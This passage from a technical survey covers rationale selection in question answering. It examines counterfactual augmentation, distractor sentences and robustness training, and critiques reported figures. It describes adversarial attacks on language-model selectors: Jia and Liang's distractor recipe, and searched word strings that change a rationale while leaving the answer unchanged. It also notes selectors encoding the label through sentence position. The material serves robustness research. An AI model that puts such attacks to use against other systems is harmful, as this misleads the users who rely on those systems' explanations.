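| Detour | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 500 / 500 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Schools | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 500 / 500 | 50% | 0 bits |
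| History | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 500 / 500 | 50% | 0 bits |

The closure and the schools are no longer correlated, so the ordinary MMI objective now selects the closure sentence. More generally, Plyler and colleagues state that with a perfect first selector, the mutual information between the untouched text and the label falls to zero, while that between the evidence and the label stays the same. This assumes that the rewritten evidence fits its new label as well as the original evidence fit the original label. The method needs no environments, and it works even when the school sentence is equally predictive in both counties, the case that INVRAT cannot detect.

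Some of the new documents are odd, such as one where the bridge stays open but drivers still take the long way round through Milton. This does no harm here, because the detour sentence is not evidence. But a second sentence of real evidence, if left unchanged, would also lose its association with the answer.

### When the first selector is wrong

A perfect first selector would make the whole procedure unnecessary. So Plyler and colleagues also analyse a selector that picks the spurious text X₂ instead of the evidence X₁ in a share α of the documents, chosen at random. In the augmented data, which they mark with a superscript a,

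p(Yᵃ | X₁ᵃ) = α p(Y) + (1 − α) p(Y | X₁)

p(Yᵃ | X₂ᵃ) = (1 − α) p(Y) + α p(Y | X₂)

Take a document with the answer yes in which the selector picks the school sentence. The generator reopens the schools and changes the answer to no, but the bridge is still closed. In this pair, the answer changes with the schools and has nothing to do with the closure. The formulas give the following for the bridge documents, if the closure and school sentences are the only candidates:

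| Documents in which the first selector picks the schools | Closure: share of yes | Closure: information | Schools: share of yes | Schools: information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 0.53 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| 30% | 78% | 0.24 bits | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| 50% | 70% | 0.12 bits | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 70% | 62% | 0.04 bits | 78% | 0.24 bits |

The procedure still works well with 30% errors, but with 70% it makes matters worse because the new selector will favour the schools more clearly than the old one did. When the two sentences start out equally informative, the break-even point is 50%. A selector with no reason to prefer either sentence is expected to have that same error rate, so rewriting helps in this case only if something has already made the first selector favour the evidence.

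In this analysis, the spurious sentence becomes more predictive only relative to the evidence. It could also become more predictive in absolute terms, since Plyler and colleagues found that their generated text was less varied than the text it replaced. Suppose the first selector always picks the sentence about the schools, and the generator writes that they are shut in every new yes document and open in every new no document. The share of yes labels among documents with shut schools would then rise from 90% to 95%.

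The paper counts augmentation as a success if the spurious text loses more information about the label than the evidence does. By that criterion, a stronger spurious signal leaves more room for error. If the schools predicted the answer 80% of the time, augmentation would count as a success up to an error rate of about 26%. If the schools were shut in 470 of the yes documents and 30 of the no documents, the limit would be about 60%. But above about 48%, the school sentence would still be more informative than the evidence after augmentation, though by a smaller margin than before. With this stronger signal, an MMI selector would also pick the school sentence more often to begin with.

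### Hotel and beer reviews

The generator consists of two masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text. One writes text for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. Their training combines two losses. One is low when the first selector and predictor assign the intended label to the rewritten review, and the other is low when a discriminator network cannot distinguish the rewritten review from a real one. In one example, the generator changed the description of a smell from mild and grainy to caramel malt and toffee, and left the remarks on colour and taste unchanged.

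Plyler and colleagues used 13,430 TripAdvisor reviews labelled for the hotel's location, and about 27,000 to 34,000 RateBeer reviews for each of three aspects. The beer reviews came in two versions, one with the natural correlations between aspects and one that Lei and colleagues had filtered to weaken them. Each selector kept 10% of the words. Besides MMI on the original data, there were two comparison methods. One rewrote the rationale without changing the label, to test whether extra data alone would help. The other swapped words in the rationale for their antonyms. The table gives the percentage of selected words that annotators had also marked, averaged over nine runs for hotels and six for beer:

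| Reviews | MMI | Same-label rewriting | Antonyms | Counterfactual rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 12.3 | 39.8 |
| Beer appearance, correlated | 56.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| Beer smell, correlated | 45.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| Beer palate, correlated | 35.0 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 41.2 |
| Beer appearance, filtered | 86.9 | 82.0 | 67.7 | 82.8 |
| Beer smell, filtered | 79.7 | 83.6 | 9.3 | 86.7 |
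| Beer palate, filtered | 46.4 | 66.0 | 10.8 | 67.8 |

Counterfactual rewriting beats MMI in six of the seven comparisons. The correlated reviews are the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because same-label rewriting made the selections worse there and changing the label made them better. On the filtered palate reviews, same-label rewriting produced nearly the whole gain, so removing a spurious correlation can't be the main reason for that gain. Results vary widely between runs (by 16 to 17 points for MMI on correlated appearance and smell), partly because some baseline runs failed to learn a useful selector.

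These scores measure plausibility. Plyler and colleagues did not test faithfulness.

Their method worked better than their theory predicts. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, the follow-up by Plyler and Chi, points out that the first selectors in these experiments had error rates too high, by that theory, for augmentation to help. It attributes the discrepancy to a less damaging kind of mistake. Suppose the selector wrongly picks the sentence on taste, but the generator replaces it with one about a terrible smell. The review now describes the smell as both great and terrible. But the taste sentence was removed rather than reversed to match the new label, so the false association does not grow as much.

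The follow-up repeats the procedure, using each new selector to choose the text for the next round. Its selectors pick one whole sentence, so it is closer to evidence selection in question answering than the word-level experiments are. Instead of using a generator, it makes a counterfactual by replacing the selected sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label. The replacements come from the 10% of rationales that gave the predictor's most confident correct predictions.

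In a simplified model with two binary signals, Plyler and Chi prove that repetition reduces the error rate if the first selector is below a certain threshold. Above it, each round makes the selector worse, until the true evidence carries no information about the label. The percentages of selected sentences that annotators had marked, averaged over three runs with standard deviations, were:

| Reviews | MMI | One round | Repeated rounds |
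| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer appearance | 47.5 ± 21.3 | 62.9 ± 23.1 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer smell | 56.0 ± 10.8 | 77.8 ± 11.9 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer palate | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 24.7 ± 5.4 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
| Hotel location | 71.0 ± 4.1 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hotel service | 66.8 ± 4.3 | 70.0 ± 5.4 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 53.9 ± 15.7 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |

The results for smell and location are impressive. For palate and cleanliness, results vary so much between runs after repeated rounds that some probably settled on the wrong aspect, as the theory predicts for a poor start.

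Rewriting did not stop the selector and predictor from developing a code, either. In most cases the selector eventually picked the first sentence for one label and a different sentence for the other. Plyler and Chi therefore discarded any checkpoint where the positions of the selected sentences differed too much between the labels.

### CREST: training on the pair

In both of these methods, the new selector treats the original and the counterfactual as two unrelated examples. Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, use the fact that they belong together. They describe CREST as a joint framework for selection and rewriting, but its parts learn in stages:

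1. A selector called the masker learns the task in the usual way. It picks words up to a fixed share of the text.
2. An editor, a small T5 language model, learns to fill in the masked words of a text given its true label. To produce a counterfactual, it receives the opposite label.
3. A new selector and predictor learn from the originals and the counterfactuals together.

The loss in the last stage is

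L = L_f + a L_c + λ ( ‖z − z\*‖² + ‖z̃ − z̃\*‖² )

L_f and L_c are the answer losses on the original and the counterfactual, and a and λ are weights. The new selector's masks for the two texts are z and z̃. The target z\* is the masker's choice in the original, and z̃\* marks the words that the editor inserted or substituted. Treviso and colleagues call the term in brackets agreement regularisation. It pulls each new rationale towards the place where the edit happened, without comparing the two rationales directly.

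This makes the first selector even more important than in Plyler and colleagues' method. If the masker picks the school sentence, the editor rewrites it so that the schools reopen, and the agreement term rewards the new selector for picking that sentence in both versions. The new selector might also learn to recognise the editor's style, which would help it match z̃\* in training but not find evidence in ordinary text.

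Treviso and colleagues tested CREST on IMDB film reviews and natural language inference (the SNLI dataset), not on question answering. They measured plausibility as the rationale's agreement with words annotators highlighted, scored by AUC, where 1 is perfect. Forward simulability is the share of cases in which a simple student model correctly predicts the classifier's output from the rationale. Counterfactual simulability is the share in which the classifier's prediction changes after an editor rewrites the rationale.

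| Training data | Film reviews: plausibility | Film reviews: counterfactual simulability | Inference: plausibility | Inference: counterfactual simulability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 0.673 | 81.2% | 0.774 | 70.0% |
| With human-written counterfactuals | 0.672 | 80.5% | 0.774 | 69.9% |
| With CREST counterfactuals | 0.676 | 84.5% | 0.778 | 70.8% |
| CREST with the agreement term | 0.690 | 86.4% | 0.781 | 70.7% |

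Forward simulability barely changed (91.4% to 91.9% on reviews, 59.3% to 59.5% on inference). Plausibility on film reviews improved by 0.017, with a standard deviation of 0.02, although Treviso and colleagues describe the improvement in plausibility as large. The five-point rise in counterfactual simulability on reviews is more convincing, and it is relevant to faithfulness because it shows that the prediction depends on the selected text more often. But like comprehensiveness, it cannot show that the text is free of spurious sentences.

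In the film review experiments, the agreement term raised accuracy by about one point on most of the other review datasets. But it lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 67.0% on inference examples that people had revised by hand.

### Changing the question instead of the document

Reviews suit these methods because each has one of two labels, and a new sentence about the smell rarely contradicts anything else in the review. Many questions, however, have no single opposite answer, and changing a fact in a passage can affect every other sentence that depends on it, as the detour through Milton showed.

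*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) pairs unedited passages with new questions. For a question from the Natural Questions dataset, a retrieval system finds other Wikipedia passages with plausible but different answers. A language model then writes a question to fit each new passage and answer. For example, "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?" leads to a question about the captain of Richmond's women's team. The method keeps an example only if at least five of six question-answering models give the intended answer. Of the remaining questions, it uses the one whose wording is closest to the original. About 25% of the examples were still faulty after the answer check, compared with 30% before.

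Paranjape and colleagues added 90,000 such examples to the 90,000 original ones. The percentages of exactly correct answers, with the passage supplied, were:

| Test set | Original data | With counterfactual questions | With questions on random passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 70.9 | 70.2 | 71.1 |
| SQuAD | 80.3 | 79.9 | 74.3 |
| HotpotQA | 50.6 | 53.4 | 45.5 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.9 | 42.9 | 32.6 |
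| AQA (written to mislead models) | 27.0 | 28.9 | 23.3 |

The gains come on unfamiliar data, and extra questions on random passages don't produce them. To measure robustness to small changes, Paranjape and colleagues also computed a pairwise consistency,

C = P( f(q′, c′) = a′ given f(q, c) = a )

where f is the model, q, c and a are the original question, passage and answer, and the primes mark the altered versions. It is the share of altered questions that the model gets right among those whose originals it got right. On test pairs made by the same method, consistency rose from 64.7% to 76.2% when the question asked about something else, and from 52.9% to 66.1% when it asked something else about the same thing. On pairs from three independent datasets the gains were smaller: 63.2% to 64.5% on AQA, 51.7% to 55.9% on AmbigQA and 44.9% to 48.9% on Quoref. (The text of the paper gives these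 gains as 5 to 7 points, which its own table does not support.)

This experiment trained only the answering model. It used no selector and didn't measure which sentences the answers depended on. The method also changes the passage along with the question, so the surrounding sentences don't stay fixed while the answer changes. Keeping them fixed removed the school sentence's advantage in the bridge documents. The method mainly teaches a model to attend to what the question asks. That might help a selector too, but neither this experiment nor those on reviews and inference tested a sentence selector for question answering.

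### When counterfactual examples do not help

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested counterfactuals written by people. They trained RoBERTa on three different sets: 1,700 ordinary inference examples, 8,300 examples made up of those 1,700 and edited versions of them, and 8,300 ordinary examples. On MNLI, whose sentences come from other sources, the model trained on the edited set did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On examples with an added, irrelevant negation, it did worse than both. Edited examples also repeat much of their originals' wording. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

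In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) argue that when edits change only some of the genuine features, the others appear spurious in training because they stay the same while the label changes. They prove that, in a linear model, such augmentation can be worse than none when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal. They found the same effect in real data. A model trained on inference examples that people had edited by inserting words reached 79.3% on other insertions but only 55.0% on edits involving negation. A model trained on ordinary examples reached 69.3% on the negation edits.

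The effect was weaker on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Training on single-word replacements helped with every type of edit tested, while training on negations slightly lowered accuracy on some other types. Adding more edited BoolQ questions also made models worse on MultiRC, perhaps because the models overfitted to the few kinds of edit in the training data. A selector faces a similar risk whenever several sentences support the answer and the rewriting changes only one. The follow-up by Plyler and Chi avoids this problem by selecting a single sentence, but MultiRC questions need more than one.

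Editors can also introduce new shortcuts. Joshi and He found that people often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, which strengthened an association already in the data. That may be why Huang and colleagues saw the drop on negated examples.

Cost also affects the comparison. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had people edit BoolQ questions so that the answer changed. With equal numbers of training questions, edited and new questions were about equally useful. When an edited question cost 60% as much as a new one, the edited questions gave 4.5% better results on MultiRC and 9% better results on small changes written by experts. But Joshi and He cite another study, which found that editing an example costs about as much as writing one.

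More varied edits seem to help. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to rewrite parts of natural language inference examples and kept about 75,000 that a second model classified as having the intended new label. These edits were far more varied than human ones, and smaller models trained on them scored about six points higher on robustness tests. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that looser rewrites worked better than minimal edits for sentiment classification.

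These negative results don't contradict those of Plyler and colleagues, who compared augmentation with the original reviews alone. Huang and colleagues' edited examples also helped by that comparison. A generator needs no additional labels, so it can be worth using even if its examples help no more than the same number of new labelled documents. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Plyler and colleagues measured which words the selector chose. Their selector improved on that measure, but its accuracy did not improve consistently. On the correlated beer reviews, accuracy rose by about two points for smell and fell by two to three for palate and appearance.

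## Adding irrelevant sentences and teaching the selector to skip them

Counterfactual rewriting changes both the evidence and the answer. A simpler edit leaves both unchanged and adds a sentence irrelevant to the question. If the model's answer changes, the model has probably used the new sentence as evidence. Researchers first added such sentences to test question-answering systems, and later to train selectors to skip them.

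In the bridge document, the new sentence might be "A landslide closed the tunnel at Ashby on Friday." This is a distractor, because its wording resembles an answer to "Did the flood close the bridge?" but it describes another event. It has no statistical relation to the answer, whereas the school sentence predicts the answer in the training data despite looking nothing like evidence. A selector could therefore learn to skip the landslide sentence and still select the school sentence.

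### Sentences that look like answers

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced the test on SQuAD. They produce a distractor in four steps:

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list.
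3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules.
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The distractor goes at the end of the paragraph. One question asks which quarterback played in Super Bowl XXXIII aged 38, and the correct answer is John Elway. A model that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean when the paragraph included the distractor "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

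Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the program tried several distractors on each model and kept the most damaging one. With one distractor chosen at random, the models averaged 46.6, while human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. In the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the distractor.

Training on distractors protected one model mainly against distractors like those it had seen. Its score on the attacked paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in training, such as "Jeff Dean". *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*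 (2019) tried a more general defence, training on small changes to the numerical representations of words, and found that it added little protection against inserted sentences.

### Selectors under attack

None of those models had a selector. A predictor can't take its answer from a sentence it never receives, so a selector that leaves out the distractor should protect it. Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* They trained their systems on ordinary documents and inserted text only at test time. There were three kinds:

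- a string of random words from the dataset's vocabulary
- a random sentence from English Wikipedia
- a distractor made from the question, such as "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago" for the question of where Super Bowl 50 took place (the answer is Levi's Stadium)

The distractor sentences for SQuAD came from Jia and Liang. A program generated those for MultiRC and FEVER by swapping words, and some read oddly, such as "Jesse and her foe enjoy the moon when they walked to the sand."

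The paper reports two measures of the rationale. Gold rationale F1 is the overlap between the selected text and the gold evidence. The attack capture rate is the average share of the inserted text that ends up in the rationale:

AR = average over documents of |inserted text ∩ rationale| / |inserted text|

For a selector that picks whole sentences, this measure is the share of documents in which it keeps the inserted sentence, which should be 0. Neither measure tests faithfulness.

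Inserting random words or random Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's score by only a point or two. The table gives the scores before and after inserting a distractor, averaged over placing it first and last. Scores are accuracy for FEVER and MultiRC and F1 for SQuAD. The selector is the information-bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues, rebuilt on the language model BERT. SPECTRA, another selector, chooses text within a fixed budget without random sampling.

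| System | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full document | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Full document, trained with evidence labels | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Selector, no evidence labels | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Selector, trained with evidence labels | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| SPECTRA, no evidence labels | 84.0 → 76.5 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

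On FEVER the selector clearly helps. It starts three points behind the full-document model and finishes almost five ahead.

The MultiRC result is less impressive than it looks. Under attack, the selector loses only 1.8 points and the full-document model loses 7.7, but the selector scores 5.3 points lower on ordinary documents, so it starts closer to the 54.8 that always giving the more common answer would score. All five systems score between 63.0 and 64.0 under attack, where the selector beats the full-document model by 0.6 points.

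On SQuAD the selector does worse than the full-document model both before and after the attack. One likely reason is the amount of text it keeps: 70% of the sentences, compared with 40% on FEVER and 20% on MultiRC. A selector that chose 70% of the sentences at random would keep the distractor 70% of the time. The score for agreement with gold evidence barely moved (86.2 to 84.9), so the selector was probably passing on the right sentence and the distractor together, which leaves the predictor with the same problem as a full-document model. (Those figures are too high to be F1 scores if one sentence is gold and the selector keeps most of the passage. They may be the share of passages in which it kept the gold sentence.)

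The SQuAD results also varied widely with the distractor's position, which the average doesn't show. The selector's F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.1 with the distractor at the end and to 40.9 with it at the beginning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a positional bias from the training data. On FEVER and MultiRC, too, the selectors picked the distractor less often the later it came.

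Selectors did well on beer reviews but badly on hotel reviews, where the task was to judge cleanliness. Adding a sentence about a dirty or clean car cut the selector's accuracy from 94.0% to 59.3% on average, and the full-document model's from 99.5% to 79.3%. The selector had learned which words matter for cleanliness but not to check what they describe. It picked the adjective in the added sentence 98.5% of the time when that adjective was "dirty" or "clean", and half the time when it was "old" or "new".

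### Why evidence labels attract distractors

On MultiRC, training with gold evidence raised the selector's agreement with that evidence from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the attack capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%. A selector choosing a fifth of the sentences at random would capture the distractor about 20% of the time, so both versions selected it more often than chance.

The two increases probably have the same cause. Annotators mark the sentences that address the question, and these tend to share its words. Few other sentences in an ordinary passage do, so a selector can reproduce much of the annotators' choice by looking for similar wording, without checking whether a sentence is about the right person or event. Such a selector is likely to mistake a distractor made from the question for strong evidence.

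Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) give much the same explanation in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, and their word-level measurements support it. Their selectors, trained on gold evidence but not on distractors, kept 60% to 92% of the distractor's words on MultiRC and FEVER, but only 8% to 18% of the other words.

The labels still helped on ordinary MultiRC documents, raising accuracy from 65.4% to 68.7%. Under attack, the selectors with and without labels were equally accurate, so the larger drop for the selector with labels was the loss of that gain. On FEVER, however, the selector with labels was slightly less accurate under attack.

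Written explanations have mixed effects as well. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained models to write a human-style free-text explanation after each answer, for natural language inference and commonsense questions. This sometimes made models more robust, mostly when there were few training examples, but with more data it could make them less robust. These models don't select sentences, but the results are another reason not to assume that a model trained on human reasons will use those reasons.

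### Augmented rationale training

Chen and colleagues also tried to teach the selector to skip irrelevant text, with a method they call augmented rationale training (ART):

1. Take a training document and draw two sentences at random from a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Insert them at random positions, leaving the answer and the original sentences unchanged.
3. Label the two inserted sentences as false evidence.
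4. Train as usual, with an extra loss that penalises the selector for choosing them.

The method needs no evidence labels and no knowledge of the distractors in the test. The drops below are calculated from the scores in the paper, because some of the differences it reports do not match those scores.

| System | Dataset | Without ART | Drop | With ART | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
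| Selector, no evidence labels | FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 | 5.2 | 87.6 → 87.0 | 0.6 |
| Selector, evidence labels | FEVER | 90.2 → 81.4 | 8.8 | 90.0 → 86.1 | 3.9 |
| Full document, evidence labels | FEVER | 91.9 → 77.1 | 14.8 | 91.8 → 78.7 | 13.1 |
| Selector, no evidence labels | MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 | 1.8 | 65.8 → 65.5 | 0.3 |
| Selector, evidence labels | MultiRC | 68.7 → 63.7 | 5.0 | 70.3 → 65.7 | 4.6 |
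| Full document, evidence labels | MultiRC | 71.5 → 64.0 | 7.5 | 69.3 → 64.8 | 4.5 |

On FEVER, ART removes nearly all the damage for the selector trained without evidence labels and barely lowers its performance on ordinary documents. The full-document model, whose predictor sees every sentence, gains much less. On MultiRC, the gains under attack are at most two points, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs. Chen and colleagues did not report results for ART on SQuAD, although distractors did more harm there than on FEVER or MultiRC.

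They also sorted the FEVER examples by what the selector kept when the distractor came first. The accuracy column is for the selector without evidence labels, before ART.

| Selector kept | Accuracy | No labels: before ART | No labels: after ART | Labels: before ART | Labels: after ART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold sentence and distractor | 83.3% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 76.7% | 25.4% |
| Gold sentence without distractor | 91.1% | 31.8% | 65.4% | 11.3% | 63.5% |
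| Distractor without gold sentence | 73.6% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 11.5% | 4.2% |
| Neither | 77.7% | 12.0% | 25.4% | 0.4% | 6.8% |

(The paper's text mislabels the category that improved as the one in which the selector keeps both sentences.)

For the selector without labels, the capture rate fell from 56.3% to 9.2%, but the share of examples in which it found the gold sentence rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. ART mostly taught it to skip the distractor. The share of examples in which it picked neither the gold sentence nor the distractor more than doubled, so in many of the examples where it used to pick the distractor instead of the gold sentence, it now seems to pick some other sentence that is not evidence.

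A quarter of the examples now have neither sentence, but the overall accuracy hardly reflects this. If each category kept its old accuracy, the new mix would give 86.7%, close to the reported 87.0%. Before ART, the selector's answers in that category were 77.7% correct, while always giving the more common label would score about 51%. The claim itself may reveal the label, an unmarked sentence may also support it, or the selector's choice of sentences may encode it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but in all such cases the user sees sentences that no annotator marked as evidence, usually beside a correct answer.

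ART also does nothing about the school sentence. It draws the inserted sentences without regard to the answer, so the counts in the bridge documents stay the same and the schools still carry 0.53 bits of information about the answer. A selector can avoid the extra loss by skipping sentences that seem out of place, but a report on schools in the flooded valley doesn't seem out of place. Skipping such sentences may also explain why training with off-topic Wikipedia sentences protects against distractors worded like the question, since these can be out of place too. For example, the FEVER distractor "Jason Bourne was unmarried" appears in an article about Jennifer Lopez.

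Inserting sentences could weaken a spurious correlation if they were of the spurious kind. Suppose each bridge document gets a second school sentence, drawn at random from the other documents. If the selector cannot tell which school sentence is the original, the one it selects points to the right answer 70% of the time instead of 90%, and carries 0.12 bits of information about the answer. But this method requires knowing in advance that school sentences are spurious, and Chen and colleagues did not try it.

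### Training on labelled distractors

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave the selector more direct help. They made one attacked copy of each training example with Jia and Liang's recipe, minus the crowdworkers, and put the distractor at a random position. The selector then learned from word-by-word labels, 0 for the distractor and 1 for everything else. Its loss is

L(ŷ, y) + λ₁ L(r̂, r) + λ₂ ‖r̂‖

where L is cross-entropy, ŷ and y are the predicted and correct answers, r̂ and r are the predicted and correct selections, and the last term discourages long rationales. In another version, r marks the gold evidence, which also excludes the distractor. The scores with BERT, before and after attack, were:

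| System | MultiRC | FEVER | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full document | 68.6 → 62.6 | 88.2 → 78.9 | 86.4 → 62.8 |
| Full document, trained on attacked copies | 67.3 → 61.6 | 88.5 → 84.8 | 86.0 → 80.4 |
| Selector, distractor labels | 69.6 → 66.2 | 87.1 → 87.7 | 86.5 → 83.1 |
| Selector, attacked copies and gold evidence | 70.5 → 69.4 | 87.5 → 87.5 | – |

Labelling the distractors raises scores by 2.7 to 4.6 points with BERT and 0.7 to 2.2 points with the stronger RoBERTa, compared with training on them unlabelled. Giving the full-document model ten attacked copies of each example instead of one did not eliminate the difference. Under attack, these selectors do little better than Chen and colleagues' selector with ART, which was trained without distractors and scored 87.0% on FEVER and 65.5% on MultiRC. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ.

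On MultiRC and FEVER, the selector with distractor labels dropped at least 94% of the distractor's words but kept more than 95% of everything else. Its output is almost useless as a rationale because a user would see nearly the whole document.

The version with gold evidence is closer to what a reader needs. With BERT on MultiRC, it kept 14.4% of the ordinary words and 9.5% of the distractor's, and it had the best accuracy under attack. But it recovered only 57.6% of the gold evidence. In one example, it left out the number of friends at a party, so it could not confirm how many thank-you cards the host had sent. With RoBERTa, adding gold evidence gave worse results on MultiRC. The selector kept 32.1% of the distractor, and accuracy under attack was 82.5%, compared with 85.1% using distractor labels alone.

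Placing the distractors in random positions keeps the selector from learning to ignore the last sentence. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not repeat Jia and Liang's other check, changing the fake answers, and they acknowledge testing only one known type of attack. The SQuAD distractors take their fake answers from a fixed list, so a selector trained on distractors made the same way might simply recognise those answers. The selector does cope with some variation, since people had edited the SQuAD test sentences but not the training sentences.

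Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, replace names, places and numbers outside the gold evidence and keep the label, rather than adding text. This is the reverse of counterfactual rewriting, which changes the evidence and the label. They also make small changes to the numerical representations of words. On MultiRC the full system reached 67.7% accuracy and a word-level evidence F1 of 57.3. Without the replaced words the figures were 66.6% and 55.5, and without either kind of change they were 63.9% and 54.7. However, the model answers from the whole document and marks its rationale afterwards, so better marking does not mean that the answer depends on the marked words.

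Li, Hu and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on film reviews, with attacks that substitute words. They report that the success rate of one attack fell from 96.7% to 26.9%. Accuracy under that attack was 38%, which is consistent with a 26.9% success rate only if the model classified 52 of the 100 test reviews correctly before the attack. Yet its accuracy on the full test set was 94%. The rise in accuracy under attack, from 3% to 38%, is therefore a safer measure of the gain.

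### A different rationale for the same answer

All these defences try to keep the answer correct. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) showed that inserted text can change the rationale without changing the answer. With full access to a trained model, they searched for short strings of words to insert at five points in every document that would change the selected rationale as much as possible while leaving the prediction the same. They tested five selector designs on five datasets, including MultiRC and FEVER.

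A comparison on beer reviews shows how this differs from a distractor. The system was SPECTRA, and the other sentences were of the kind that Chen and colleagues had written:

| Inserted text | Accuracy | Agreement with gold evidence | Attack capture rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings found by search | 91.7 → 91.1 | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51.1% |
| Hand-written sentences | 91.1 → 76.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 | 14.9% |

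The hand-written sentences changed many answers but hardly changed the rationale, while the strings did the reverse. A test that records only accuracy would not detect the strings' damage to the rationale, and a user would see a correct answer with meaningless words as the reason for it. In 57% of the affected beer reviews, Lei and colleagues' original design shifted its selection to punctuation or other empty words.

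It is unclear why the answer stays the same. The rationale may still contain some of the evidence, the predictor may give a default answer, or the selector may signal the answer through its choice of words. In the last two cases, the answer would not depend on what the selected words mean, with or without an attack.

The usual improvements did not help. Selectors trained on gold evidence still selected more meaningless words under attack, and BERT was generally more vulnerable than an older type of network. Adversarial training on altered examples from Li, Hu and colleagues was meant to keep the answer stable, but it did not significantly protect the rationale on film reviews or MultiRC. Attack strings found on one model also worked on others, though less well, so an attacker might not need access to the target model.

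Findings conflict on how the position of added text affects selectors. On film reviews and MultiRC, Zhang, Kong and colleagues found that strings near the end of the document did more damage, which they attribute to gold evidence lying near the end. They present this as agreeing with Chen and colleagues, who had found the opposite, that selectors picked late distractors less often.

Explanations computed after the prediction share this weakness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that small changes to the input can greatly alter them without changing the prediction. Zhang, Kong and colleagues call for defences that protect the rationale itself but do not offer one. ART would be a natural candidate because it trains the selection directly, but their experiments did not include it.

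## Penalizing correct answers given without the full evidence

A selector can skip every distractor and still fail by leaving evidence out. A model can often answer a question that needs several facts correctly from only one. *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about which country gained independence when the Second World War ended. The passage says that Korea gained independence in 1945, but doesn't give the year the war ended. The model still answers "Korea" because the question asks for a country and the passage names only one. It would probably give the same answer if the question were about the First World War.

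The sentence about Korea is real evidence, unlike the school sentence in the bridge documents. But the rule that the only country in the passage must be the answer is spurious. The MMI objective won't correct this, because a sentence dating the end of the war doesn't improve the prediction once the predictor gets the answer from the Korea sentence. The user then sees a correct answer beside a true and relevant sentence that doesn't establish that answer.

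### How many questions one paragraph can answer

Multi-hop questions are questions that need several linked facts. The usual test is HotpotQA, which gives ten paragraphs per question, two of them labeled as containing the evidence. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that cannot link paragraphs because it runs BERT on each one separately. It takes its answer from the paragraph rated most likely to contain one. Its F1 was 67.08, while the best comparable system at the time scored 69.76. F1 was still 52.13 when each question was cut to five words, starting from the question word.

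People can do this too. Graduate students scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs, and 82.06 when Min and colleagues withheld the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer. The researchers also sorted 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had weak distractors. In one case, only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government post.
- 26 included redundant detail. One question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures also describes him as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
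- 8 were ordinary single-fact questions.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

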